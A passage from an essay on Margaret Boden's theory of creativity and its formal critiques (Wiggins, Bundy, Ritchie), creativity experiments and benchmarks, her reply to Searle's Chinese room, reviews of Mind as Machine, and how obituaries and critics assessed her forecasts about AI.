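For example, if a melody has four notes and each can be any of twelve pitches, the universe contains 12^4, or 20,736, melodies. If R allows only the seven notes of C major, 7^4, or 2,401, remain. Suppose a composer always starts on C and moves one step up or down the scale each time. (Notes an octave apart count as the same, so a step down from C leads to B.) With two options for each of three moves, the composer can reach 2^3, or 8, melodies and will never write the other 2,393 that belong to the style.

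Suppose E accepts only melodies that end on C. Three single steps never lead back to C, so all eight melodies fail, although 343 melodies in the space would pass. Wiggins calls this "generative uninspiration", and his usual remedy is to change T. If the composer allows leaps, they can reach C–E–G–C, which was already in the space.

Adding F sharp changes R. The space grows to 8^4, or 4,096, melodies, of which 1,695 broke the old rules. The step-by-step composer cannot write any of these new melodies, because F sharp is four steps from C in either direction and the composer takes only three. R and T can therefore change independently, and Boden's "transformation" corresponds to changing R.

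The idea of adding F sharp could itself come from a search. If any set of one or more pitches counts as a scale, twelve pitches yield 4,095 possible scales. A program could search through them, using one set of rules for which scales are acceptable, another for moving between them and a third for which are worth having. It would then be exploring scales instead of melodies. Wiggins showed that transformation in general is exploration one level up. He also required the creator to be in some sense aware of its own rules, and put happy accidents in a separate category.

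### Where exploring ends and transforming begins

If transformation is just exploration one level up, Boden may not have needed two kinds. Alan Bundy, who had suggested the two-level view in 1994, made this point with an example from rugby in a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). A team that invents a new tactic explores the game, while the International Rugby Board transforms it by changing the rules for scrums. But the board is also exploring a space of possible rules, guided by what is safe and what spectators enjoy. Bundy added that when a computer does something similar, a human programmer has usually already done the hard part by building the higher-level space.

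Graeme Ritchie, one of JAPE's designers, had a related worry that the terms "conceptual space" and "transformation" were too vague to test whether the highest creativity transforms a space, though still useful to people writing programs. In *A closer look at creativity as search*, he later tightened Wiggins's definitions and noted that membership of a style is often a matter of degree. Wiggins uses R to score each idea from 0 to 1 and counts anything that scores at least 0.5 as inside the space. If one listener gave a melody with a passing F sharp 0.6 and another gave it 0.4, the same melody would count as exploration for the first and transformation for the second. The classification also depends on how the space is described, since F sharp breaks the rules of "C major" but is ordinary in "tonal music".

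Boden replied to Wiggins that an explorer keeps all the initial rules of the space, whereas a transformer changes some of them, even if higher rules govern the change. But she conceded that there was no clear boundary, because any change to the rules, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before. She advised counting small tweaks as exploration and judging case by case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. She made the same concession to Bundy, writing that one could treat tonal harmony from the Renaissance to Schoenberg as a single space, or count the move from single-key melodies to melodies that change key as a transformation. Comparing the successive spaces would still help to show what was new.

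Boden answered the objection that the programmer had done the hard part by saying that an evolutionary program's space may itself evolve. Her best example was an accident at Sussex. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell were using an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator in real hardware, and got a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour also depended on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Nobody had given the system any information about radio waves. Boden did not claim too much for this, since the researchers could hardly have planned it.

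Her reply preserves the distinction as a way to describe change, provided people agree on what the rules were. It does not justify ranking transformation above exploration, as she tended to do. Wiggins points out that a change to R might add only one idea of little interest, while a search of the existing space might turn up something extremely hard to find.

### Conferences, jazz and drawing robots

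When Boden included a chapter on creativity in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, most people, including her friends in AI, asked her why on earth she was doing it. By 1999 the subject had its own series of research meetings. Ventura, Pease and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the International Conference on Computational Creativity*, trace how these grew through annual workshops into the first full conference. Boden contributed the vocabulary and many of the questions. Wiggins, Ritchie and others supplied the formal definitions, and other people wrote most of the programs.

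Paul Hodgson, whose doctorate Boden supervised, did write one. *Music Is All In The Mind* (Hodgson, 1998) describes a program that improvised in the style of Charlie Parker. The saxophonist Courtney Pine played with it on the BBC's *Tomorrow's World* and called it "bloody brilliant". Hodgson assumed that musicians learn melodies in chunks and return to the ones they like, so the program built new phrases by selecting and recombining chunks. In Boden's terms, it combined familiar material while exploring bebop. It could not change its own rules, as Hodgson readily acknowledged. He does not mention Boden in the article, so it is unclear how much she influenced the design.

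Her ideas are easier to trace in the DrawBots project, which began in 2005. The artist Paul Brown had tried for about three decades to make computer art that did not show his personal style, or "signature", and had failed. He wondered whether a machine could evolve such art instead. Husbands joined the project, and in the Cognitive Science Society collection he remembers Boden gently leading the early discussions of whether this was feasible. In *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art*, Boden found reasons both for believing and for doubting that evolved art could lose the artist's signature.

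In *The DrawBots*, Brown, Bigge and colleagues started with agency and novelty as minimal conditions for creativity. They took novelty from Boden's P-creativity and widened it to cover behaviour as well as thought. A robot's action could be new relative to its own past or to the rest of its population. They knew these conditions were too weak. Someone who puts their head in the oven and announces that "we need milk, butter, and bread" is doing something new of their own accord, but hardly anyone would call it creative.

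The first experiments used a simulated robot with a pen between its wheels and a line sensor underneath. The researchers evolved 100 controllers for 600 generations. They rewarded a controller for raising or lowering the pen soon after the sensor detected a change, without specifying what to draw. The evolved robots followed the walls and drew around the edge of the arena. When the researchers also rewarded marks across the whole floor, the robots turned away from the walls and drew in the middle.

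These robots could not judge their drawings. The line sensor covered a patch two millimetres square, so they could not detect an overall pattern or tell when a drawing was finished. Brown and colleagues had run into the difficulty that Boden described, and they planned to build in a simple preference by giving each robot a detector for fractals, patterns that look similar at different magnifications, and rewarding it for making them. A robot would then have a reason to alter some marks, leave others alone and eventually stop. But the researchers had chosen the preference, so some of their taste was bound to remain in the drawings.

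Boden's work with the artist Ernest Edmonds was more philosophical. They met in 1976, got to know each other properly at a workshop in a Queensland rainforest in 1991, and later wrote *From Fingers to Digits*, a book on computer art. They also classified computer art by how artists make it, which affects who gets the credit. In generative art, the artist writes a program and leaves it to run, and people tend to call the program creative. In interactive art, the audience's movements change the work, so the credit goes to the artist or the participants. Edmonds made interactive art himself, and in 2007 curators in Washington showed one of his interactive pieces alongside paintings by Mark Rothko. In this work, Boden learned at least as much from artists as they did from her. Edmonds recalls that when Cohen explained his preference for elegant software, she asked why he "bothered to clean it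 up".

### Language models

In the 2010 essay, Boden wrote that putting everything Jane Austen knew into a computer would "take forever". Developers of large language models avoided this problem by training the models on enormous quantities of text. Researchers now use her categories, or similar ones, to test these models.

*CreativeBench* (2026) has one set of problems for combinational creativity and another for exploratory creativity. Its designers derived both from difficult source problems, so that models could not rely on memory, and scored the answers for correctness and novelty. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, solved fewer than 60 per cent of the problems in either set at the first attempt. Stronger models have come out since, so the more useful finding is that increasing model size helped combination more than exploration. The researchers suggest that larger models get better at connecting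 distant subjects, while exploration requires them to move away from the most common solutions.

This reverses Boden's order of difficulty but fits her reason for it. She thought combination was hard for computers because they lacked knowledge, and language models have a great deal of it. The comparison is loose, however, because Boden counts a street artist's routine portraits as exploration, even though they don't depart from any common pattern.

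*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) applies the categories to AI agents that make repeated attempts at machine-learning tasks. A judge lists each attempt's features, such as its model type, training method and data columns, and compares them with those of the agent's earlier attempts. A repeat or a tiny adjustment is "Routine" and scores 0. An attempt is "Combinational" if every feature that changed since the last attempt had appeared in an earlier one, but the combination is new. For example, an agent might try one model with one set of columns, then a second model with different columns, and then the second model with the original columns. The other labels are "Exploratory", a hybrid of combinational and exploratory, and "Transformational".

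The judge measures novelty against the agent's own record, so this is a test of P-creativity. It also illustrates Ritchie's worry, because whoever chooses the features on the list and which changes count as transformational has already decided where exploration ends.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns the three kinds into instructions for reasoning. A language model can borrow structure from elsewhere, vary a solution within the existing rules, or change the rules about which solutions are allowed.

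### The proofs of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximations is computationally intractable. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Boden had died the year before, so applying her theory to the proof is an extrapolation.

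The proof is H-creative, since nobody had found one before, and it surprised an expert. It is harder to say which kind of creativity it represents, because Boden's categories describe how an idea comes about, and a finished proof does not show that. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37, a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploratory because it followed the rules of Go, and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational. By that standard the proof is exploratory, because it follows the ordinary rules of mathematics. In Wiggins's terms, it was always in the space, but no earlier T had reached it. But if the space contains only the kinds of construction that complexity theorists knew how to build, a completely new kind lies outside it and the proof is transformational. If the model assembled the construction from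 techniques in its training data, the proof could arguably be called combinational.

The proof also came in a version for Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A machine can therefore both generate a proof and check it, and nobody has to choose among the results as Sims did. This fits Boden's exception for fields with clear criteria, such as mathematics. But correctness is only part of a proof's value, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of something trivial. Boden noted that nobody has defined elegance in a scientific theory, and that whether a result is interesting depends on what else people are working on. In this case, mathematicians had decided long before that the conjecture was worth proving.

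## How obituaries, colleagues and critics judged her place in AI history

Boden died in Brighton on 18 July 2025, aged 88, and most of the people who then assessed her career in print had known her. Dave Cliff, who wrote The Guardian's obituary (1 August), had worked on evolved robots in the school she ran. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, wrote the obituary in Nature (12 August) and later joined a panel on Boden's legacy at Sussex. Michael Rosenwald, the reporter who wrote the obituary in The New York Times (14 August), was the only one of the three with no obvious tie to her.

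Even that account relied on people close to her. Its most quoted verdict comes from her former student Blay Whitby, and its joke about her Mac ("I can't cope with the damn things") comes from *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018), an interview for the University of Sussex website. The university's obituary quotes the same interview. Institutions connected to her repeated other lines too. *Margaret Boden*, a profile by Cambridge's AI research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, credits her with helping to develop "the world's first academic programme in cognitive science", which is the British Academy's wording. Boden was an adviser to the centre and a fellow of the academy, so the repetition adds no evidence for the claim.

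The notices differ in emphasis depending on who published them. The Sussex vice-chancellor, Sasha Roseneil, praised the interdisciplinary work Boden had built up there. Richard Catlow, for the Royal Institution, remembered her as a former chair of its council who could explain her subject to the public, and who gave evening lectures there on creativity in 1990 and on artificial life in 2002. *Margaret Boden Obituary* (Bryson, 2025), as listed on Bryson's website, is subtitled "Cognitive Scientist Who Defined the Area of Computational Creativity". Nature's subtitle, that Boden explored how machines might emulate human imagination, is safer, since other people wrote most of the formal definitions.

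Friends and former students can report things that nobody else saw, such as how Boden ran an appointment panel. They are less well placed to judge what the field would have looked like without her, and tributes don't come from people she failed to interest. Accounts by two people who never met her are a useful check. Caterina Moruzzi was once at the same conference as Boden but was too hesitant to approach her. On Leiter Reports, she describes picking up *The Creative Mind* in the second year of a doctorate, when she doubted whether abstract questions about musical works were worth the effort. The book turned her towards creativity in people and machines. Luís Espírito Santo credits Boden with giving researchers words for different kinds of creativity, which helped them notice and study each one.

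Both of them work on creativity, however. A reader who had worked on AI in the 1980s, and had since gone back to it, commented on Slashdot's *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies At 88*, which quotes the New York Times obituary at length. Neither this reader nor the few co-workers they asked had heard of her. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that she was less well known among engineers than a reader of the obituaries might expect.

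### A philosopher who shaped science

Whitby called Boden "a philosopher who has informed, inspired and shaped science" on BBC radio in 2014, eleven years before The New York Times used the claim. He added that scientists who think philosophers have nothing to tell them should look at her work. Many scientists say she inspired them, but showing that she shaped a science requires examples of researchers who did something differently because of her.

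Computational creativity passes that test because people built programs and experiments around her categories, but evolutionary robotics mostly doesn't. Honours from scientific bodies are also better evidence than a former student's praise. The American, British and European AI associations all made her a fellow, and in 2017 she received the Allen Newell Award, which two American computing societies give for unusually broad work or work that links computing to other disciplines. Philosophers also recognised her. Academia Europaea's *Margaret Boden* records her 1993 election to its section for philosophy, theology and religious studies.

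Hilary Putnam reviewed Boden's essay collection *Minds and Mechanisms* critically in *Machines with a Point of View*, published in the London Review of Books in February 1982. Putnam had proposed in the 1960s that mental states are like the states of a computing machine, an idea he later abandoned. He found the book "somewhat breathless" and thought Boden wrote in two modes. She announced in her selling mode that "we now have machines with a point of view of their own", but in her disclaimer mode she warned against the imperial ambitions of AI researchers and denied that a computer could even in principle be conscious, or have thoughts that were literally about anything. Putnam had found a real difficulty, because if the machines have a point of view only metaphorically, it is not clear how much they can explain about people, who have one literally.

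John Searle had raised a similar question in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined someone who reads only English in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside matches the characters by shape to those in the book and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that no program could be enough for understanding, however well it answered. He thought brains understand because of the causal powers of their biology.

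Boden debated Searle in 1984 in Channel 4's *Voices* series. In the Cognitive Science Society collection, Mike Sharples still recommends the programme. At the dinner after his doctoral examination, also in 1984, Boden and Edinburgh's senior academics discussed Searle's argument all evening, and Sharples couldn't follow any of it. She set out her full reply to Searle in "Escaping from the Chinese Room", a chapter of *Computer Models of Mind* (1988).

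Boden began with Searle's biological argument, which compared understanding to photosynthesis, a process that depends on particular chemicals. She replied that biochemists know what photosynthesis produces, so they can test whether another substance produces it too. Nobody has a comparable account of what a brain produces when someone understands a sentence, or of why the chemistry of nerve cells should be able to produce it. It is as hard to see how grey matter gives rise to meaning as it is to see how silicon could, yet we know that grey matter does, so intuition is a poor reason to rule silicon out.

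She then took up a variation that Searle had already considered, in which the room is inside a robot's head, a camera supplies the incoming symbols, and the outgoing symbols move the robot's limbs. Searle said that the person in the room would still understand nothing. Boden thought the question should be about the robot instead. She argued that people understand English, and that their brains make this possible without understanding English themselves. The person in the room plays the part of the robot's brain, so their ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the robot understands it.

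Boden's most original point was that the person in Searle's Chinese room does understand something, because they can read the rule book. If the comparison with a computer is fair, the computer must have some equivalent understanding, and Boden found it in what programs do. An instruction to compare two symbols is more than a mark with a certain shape, because a machine that runs it compares them. She argued that these built-in effects give a program the beginnings of meaning, though very little compared with a Chinese speaker's understanding of Chinese.

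An obvious reply to this last argument is that people can follow a rule book because they already have a language, whereas a processor only needs the right wiring. A washing machine's dial also has regular effects, but hardly anyone would say that it means something to the machine. Boden still showed that "symbols without meaning" is too simple a description of a running program, though she neither showed nor claimed that a program could understand Chinese.

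The chapter became one of the standard replies to Searle. Boden reprinted it beside Searle's original paper in *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990), an Oxford collection she edited. Searle's argument has remained much better known than any answer to it. *John Searle obituary* (David, 2025) repeats The Guardian's one-line summary of Searle's life, in which the thought experiment "rebuts the idea that computers can think as humans do".

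### *Mind as Machine* and its reviewers

Boden's two-volume history of cognitive science came out in 2006. Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'*, estimated its length at a million words, with more than 4,000 bibliography entries. The book covers everything from early automata and cybernetics through psychology, anthropology and linguistics to classical AI, neural networks, neuroscience and artificial life. Whitby says Boden checked with him the few details he knew first-hand. Pasha Parpia, who commented on draft chapters, remembers her saying she meant the whole to be taken as a single entity.

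Vincent Müller called the book a crowning achievement but complained that it was "not a book for readers". He found it too long to read through and too scattered for anyone to look up a single topic. The chapter on neural networks has section headings such as "Lamps Invisible" and "The Worm Turns", which give no clue to their subject. He compared the book to a jungle through which Boden leads the reader on crisscrossing paths without a map.

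Müller thought Boden's use of computation to unify the field was a deeper problem than the layout. In the strict sense, computation means what a Turing machine can do, which is to follow a finite list of exact rules step by step. Boden accepted that this excludes cybernetics and even some work on neural networks, which both belong in her history, so she proposed a wider sense. She suggested, among other definitions, that computation is whatever methods people actually use in computer modelling, which Müller found circular. If the term covers every kind of mechanism, then cells and economies compute too, and the claim that the mind is a computer means very little. Müller thought Boden had wrongly assumed that the field was unified, though he did not blame her for failing to unify a field that was fragmenting anyway.

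The journal Artificial Intelligence ran a symposium on the book in 2007, with reviews by the philosopher Paul Thagard, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman and Noam Chomsky. Thagard (2007), in *Theory and experiment in cognitive science*, found it "masterfully broad and informative" as a history of computational theories, but thought it gave a somewhat misleading picture of the field by neglecting research in psychology and neuroscience. The book has chapters on both subjects, so he presumably meant that they contain too little experimental work. This is a fair criticism of Boden, who held that a program is only a theory until psychologists have tested it.

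In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, Chomsky (2007) discussed only what Boden had written about him and his followers. He called virtually all of it fanciful and objected that she usually argued by quoting someone who agreed with her.

Several of Chomsky's objections concern matters of fact. Boden had written that linguists who departed from his theories were "locked out" of university departments. Chomsky replied that her only example had been a full professor in his own department at MIT throughout the years of dissent. She had also attributed his attack on behaviourism to political passion. He said his famous 1959 review of B. F. Skinner contained no politics, and her evidence came from a later article about a different, openly political book by Skinner. Finally, she had repeated a critic's charge that his school was obsessed with English. But Chomsky's early work was on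 Hebrew, the MIT programme's first large grammar was of Hidatsa, a Native American language, and its first doctoral thesis was on Turkish.

Chomsky has the stronger case on these points, with one exception. Boden quoted him as saying that he had not hesitated to propose a general principle of language on the basis of a single language. In his 2007 review, Chomsky wrote that the quotation was "presumably invented", but he had published nearly the same sentence in 1980, in the proceedings of a debate with Jean Piaget. He defended the idea anyway, arguing that all children can learn any human language, so a fact about how they learn one of them may reveal something about the capacity they all share.

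The theoretical disputes are less one-sided. Boden had doubted whether "universal grammar" exists, citing researchers who thought the genetic endowment for language might be a combination of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Chomsky answered that the term means the theory of whatever genetic endowment lets a child, but not a kitten, learn to speak, so doubting it meant believing in miracles. If that endowment is a combination of other abilities, he said, then the combination is universal grammar. This defends the term but doesn't answer Boden's question of whether people inherit anything specific to language.

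Boden and Chomsky also quarrelled about mathematics. Chomsky's early grammars used transformations, rules that turn one sentence structure into another. Boden reported a proof that such grammars have the full power of a Turing machine, and concluded that the theory was empty because it would allow any language. Chomsky replied that the proof deals only with strings of words, while his theory was about their structures. The phrase "old men and women", for example, is one string with two structures, depending on whether the women are old too. The distinction is sound, and a proof about strings can't by itself show that a theory of structures is empty.

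Boden preferred generalised phrase structure grammar, a rival to Chomsky's theory, partly because computers could process it efficiently. Chomsky said that other researchers had proved the opposite twenty years earlier. A programmer can translate any single grammar of this kind into a simpler form that a computer processes quickly, though the translation may be enormous. The results Chomsky cited concern a different problem, in which a machine must handle any grammar it is given.

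Gerald Gazdar, Boden's colleague at Sussex, was the leading figure behind the rival theory. She also admitted that she lacked the mathematics to read Chomsky's first major work and relied on what his critics said about it. She had always depended on other people for technical detail. This worked well when someone like Husbands was there to explain his own equations, but in linguistics many of the people she relied on were on one side of a feud.

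Boden's *Odd man out* (2008) answered all three reviewers in the same journal. She said that Thagard and Feldman had engaged seriously with the book and that Chomsky had not. She called his review unscholarly and defamatory, and said it was bound to mislead readers about the book's tone as well as its content. Chomsky had declined to judge the rest of the two volumes, so his review damages her account of linguistics but does little to change Müller's and Thagard's assessments of the other chapters.

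### Was she prescient?

The New York Times wrote that Boden's use of computing concepts led her to "prescient insights about the possibilities and limitations of artificial intelligence". One Slashdot reader answered, "citation required". The request is reasonable, because her views on the limits of AI include forecasts about what machines would be able to do and a separate claim about whether they could feel.

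In Bealing's January 2018 interview, Boden said that she wouldn't be surprised if no AI system ever became more intelligent than a human across the board. She was much firmer about conversation, calling it "sheer fantasy" that a machine could ever converse "in a rich and subtle way about matters of human interest" with an educated person. The headline exaggerated this into a claim that AI would never match an intelligent human.

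On any ordinary reading, the forecast about conversation was wrong. Educated people now discuss novels, illness and moral philosophy at length with language models, which respond to irony and changes of tone. Someone could defend the forecast by saying that a conversation is rich only if both parties have lived through something, but then the forecast would no longer be about ability, and no conversation, however good, could count against it.

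Her more cautious remark, about general intelligence, has not been disproved, but it looks much less safe than it did. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete on half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. These tasks cover only a small part of what a person can do, but Boden was speaking of "never", and the length of task that models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months.

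The obituaries appeared more than a year before those results, but their writers could have checked the forecast about conversation, since chatbots were already in everyday use by August 2025.

In 2018 Boden told Bealing that AI's recent advances were technical rather than theoretical, because computers had become powerful enough to use ideas from the 1980s. This is largely true of the neural networks behind today's systems, but she evidently did not expect that even more computing power and far more text would take the same ideas so much further.

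The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her 2018 essay for Aeon magazine, in which she said that robots "certainly won't want to" take over society, because a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". She had held a similar view since at least 1981, when she published the book whose disclaimers Putnam noticed. METR's measurements have no bearing on this claim, since a system can finish a day's programming whether or not it cares about the result. But the claim is less reassuring than she made it sound, because a machine with no feelings might still do a great deal of harm in pursuit of a goal, just as a chess program beats its opponent without wanting to win.

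Boden's moral criticism of robot companions for old people is the remark from the interview that matters most today. She had no objection to a robot that played music to them, but thought that one meant to hold "emotionally sensible conversations" with them would be a terrible betrayal of their dignity. She didn't accept that it was better than leaving them alone. Her question is now a practical one for families and care homes, because machines converse well enough that more people might want one as a companion.

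### Since her death

Sussex's annual Boden lecture on 29 April 2026 was about computer vision. According to Kossowska, the philosopher Ron Chrisley, a former colleague, first spoke about Boden's life, and Lourdes Agapito then lectured on "Learning to See the 3D World". The subject was close to Max Clowes's early work on line drawings.

The memorial day on 30 June brought together many of the people who had written about her. The University of Sussex programme listed Cliff in the morning, Yvonne Rogers speaking on "Maggie – the storyteller", and Bryson, Chrisley, Parpia and Anil Seth on the closing panel. The afternoon was less personal. It had a link to that year's International Conference on Computational Creativity in Portugal, and the talks, including one by Dustin Stokes on generative AI and autonomy, applied Boden's ideas to current work.

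The science writer Philip Ball, writing in The New World in July, thinks *Mind as Machine* anticipated much of today's discussion of AI, and wonders whether Boden would have been dismayed by how casually company heads and scientists now suggest that their machines are conscious. Given what she wrote about computers' goals, she probably would have been. Ball also credits her with recognising early that AI research needed to embrace what was known about the human mind. This is doubtful as an account of how AI succeeded, because the developers of language models got most of their results from data and computing power, with little help from psychology or philosophy. Sharples makes a more modest case for her in the Cognitive Science Society collection. He values the older kind of program, which people can build, take apart and compare with human thinking, and he thinks Boden's insistence on understanding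 the mechanism matters more now that most AI systems learn from data.
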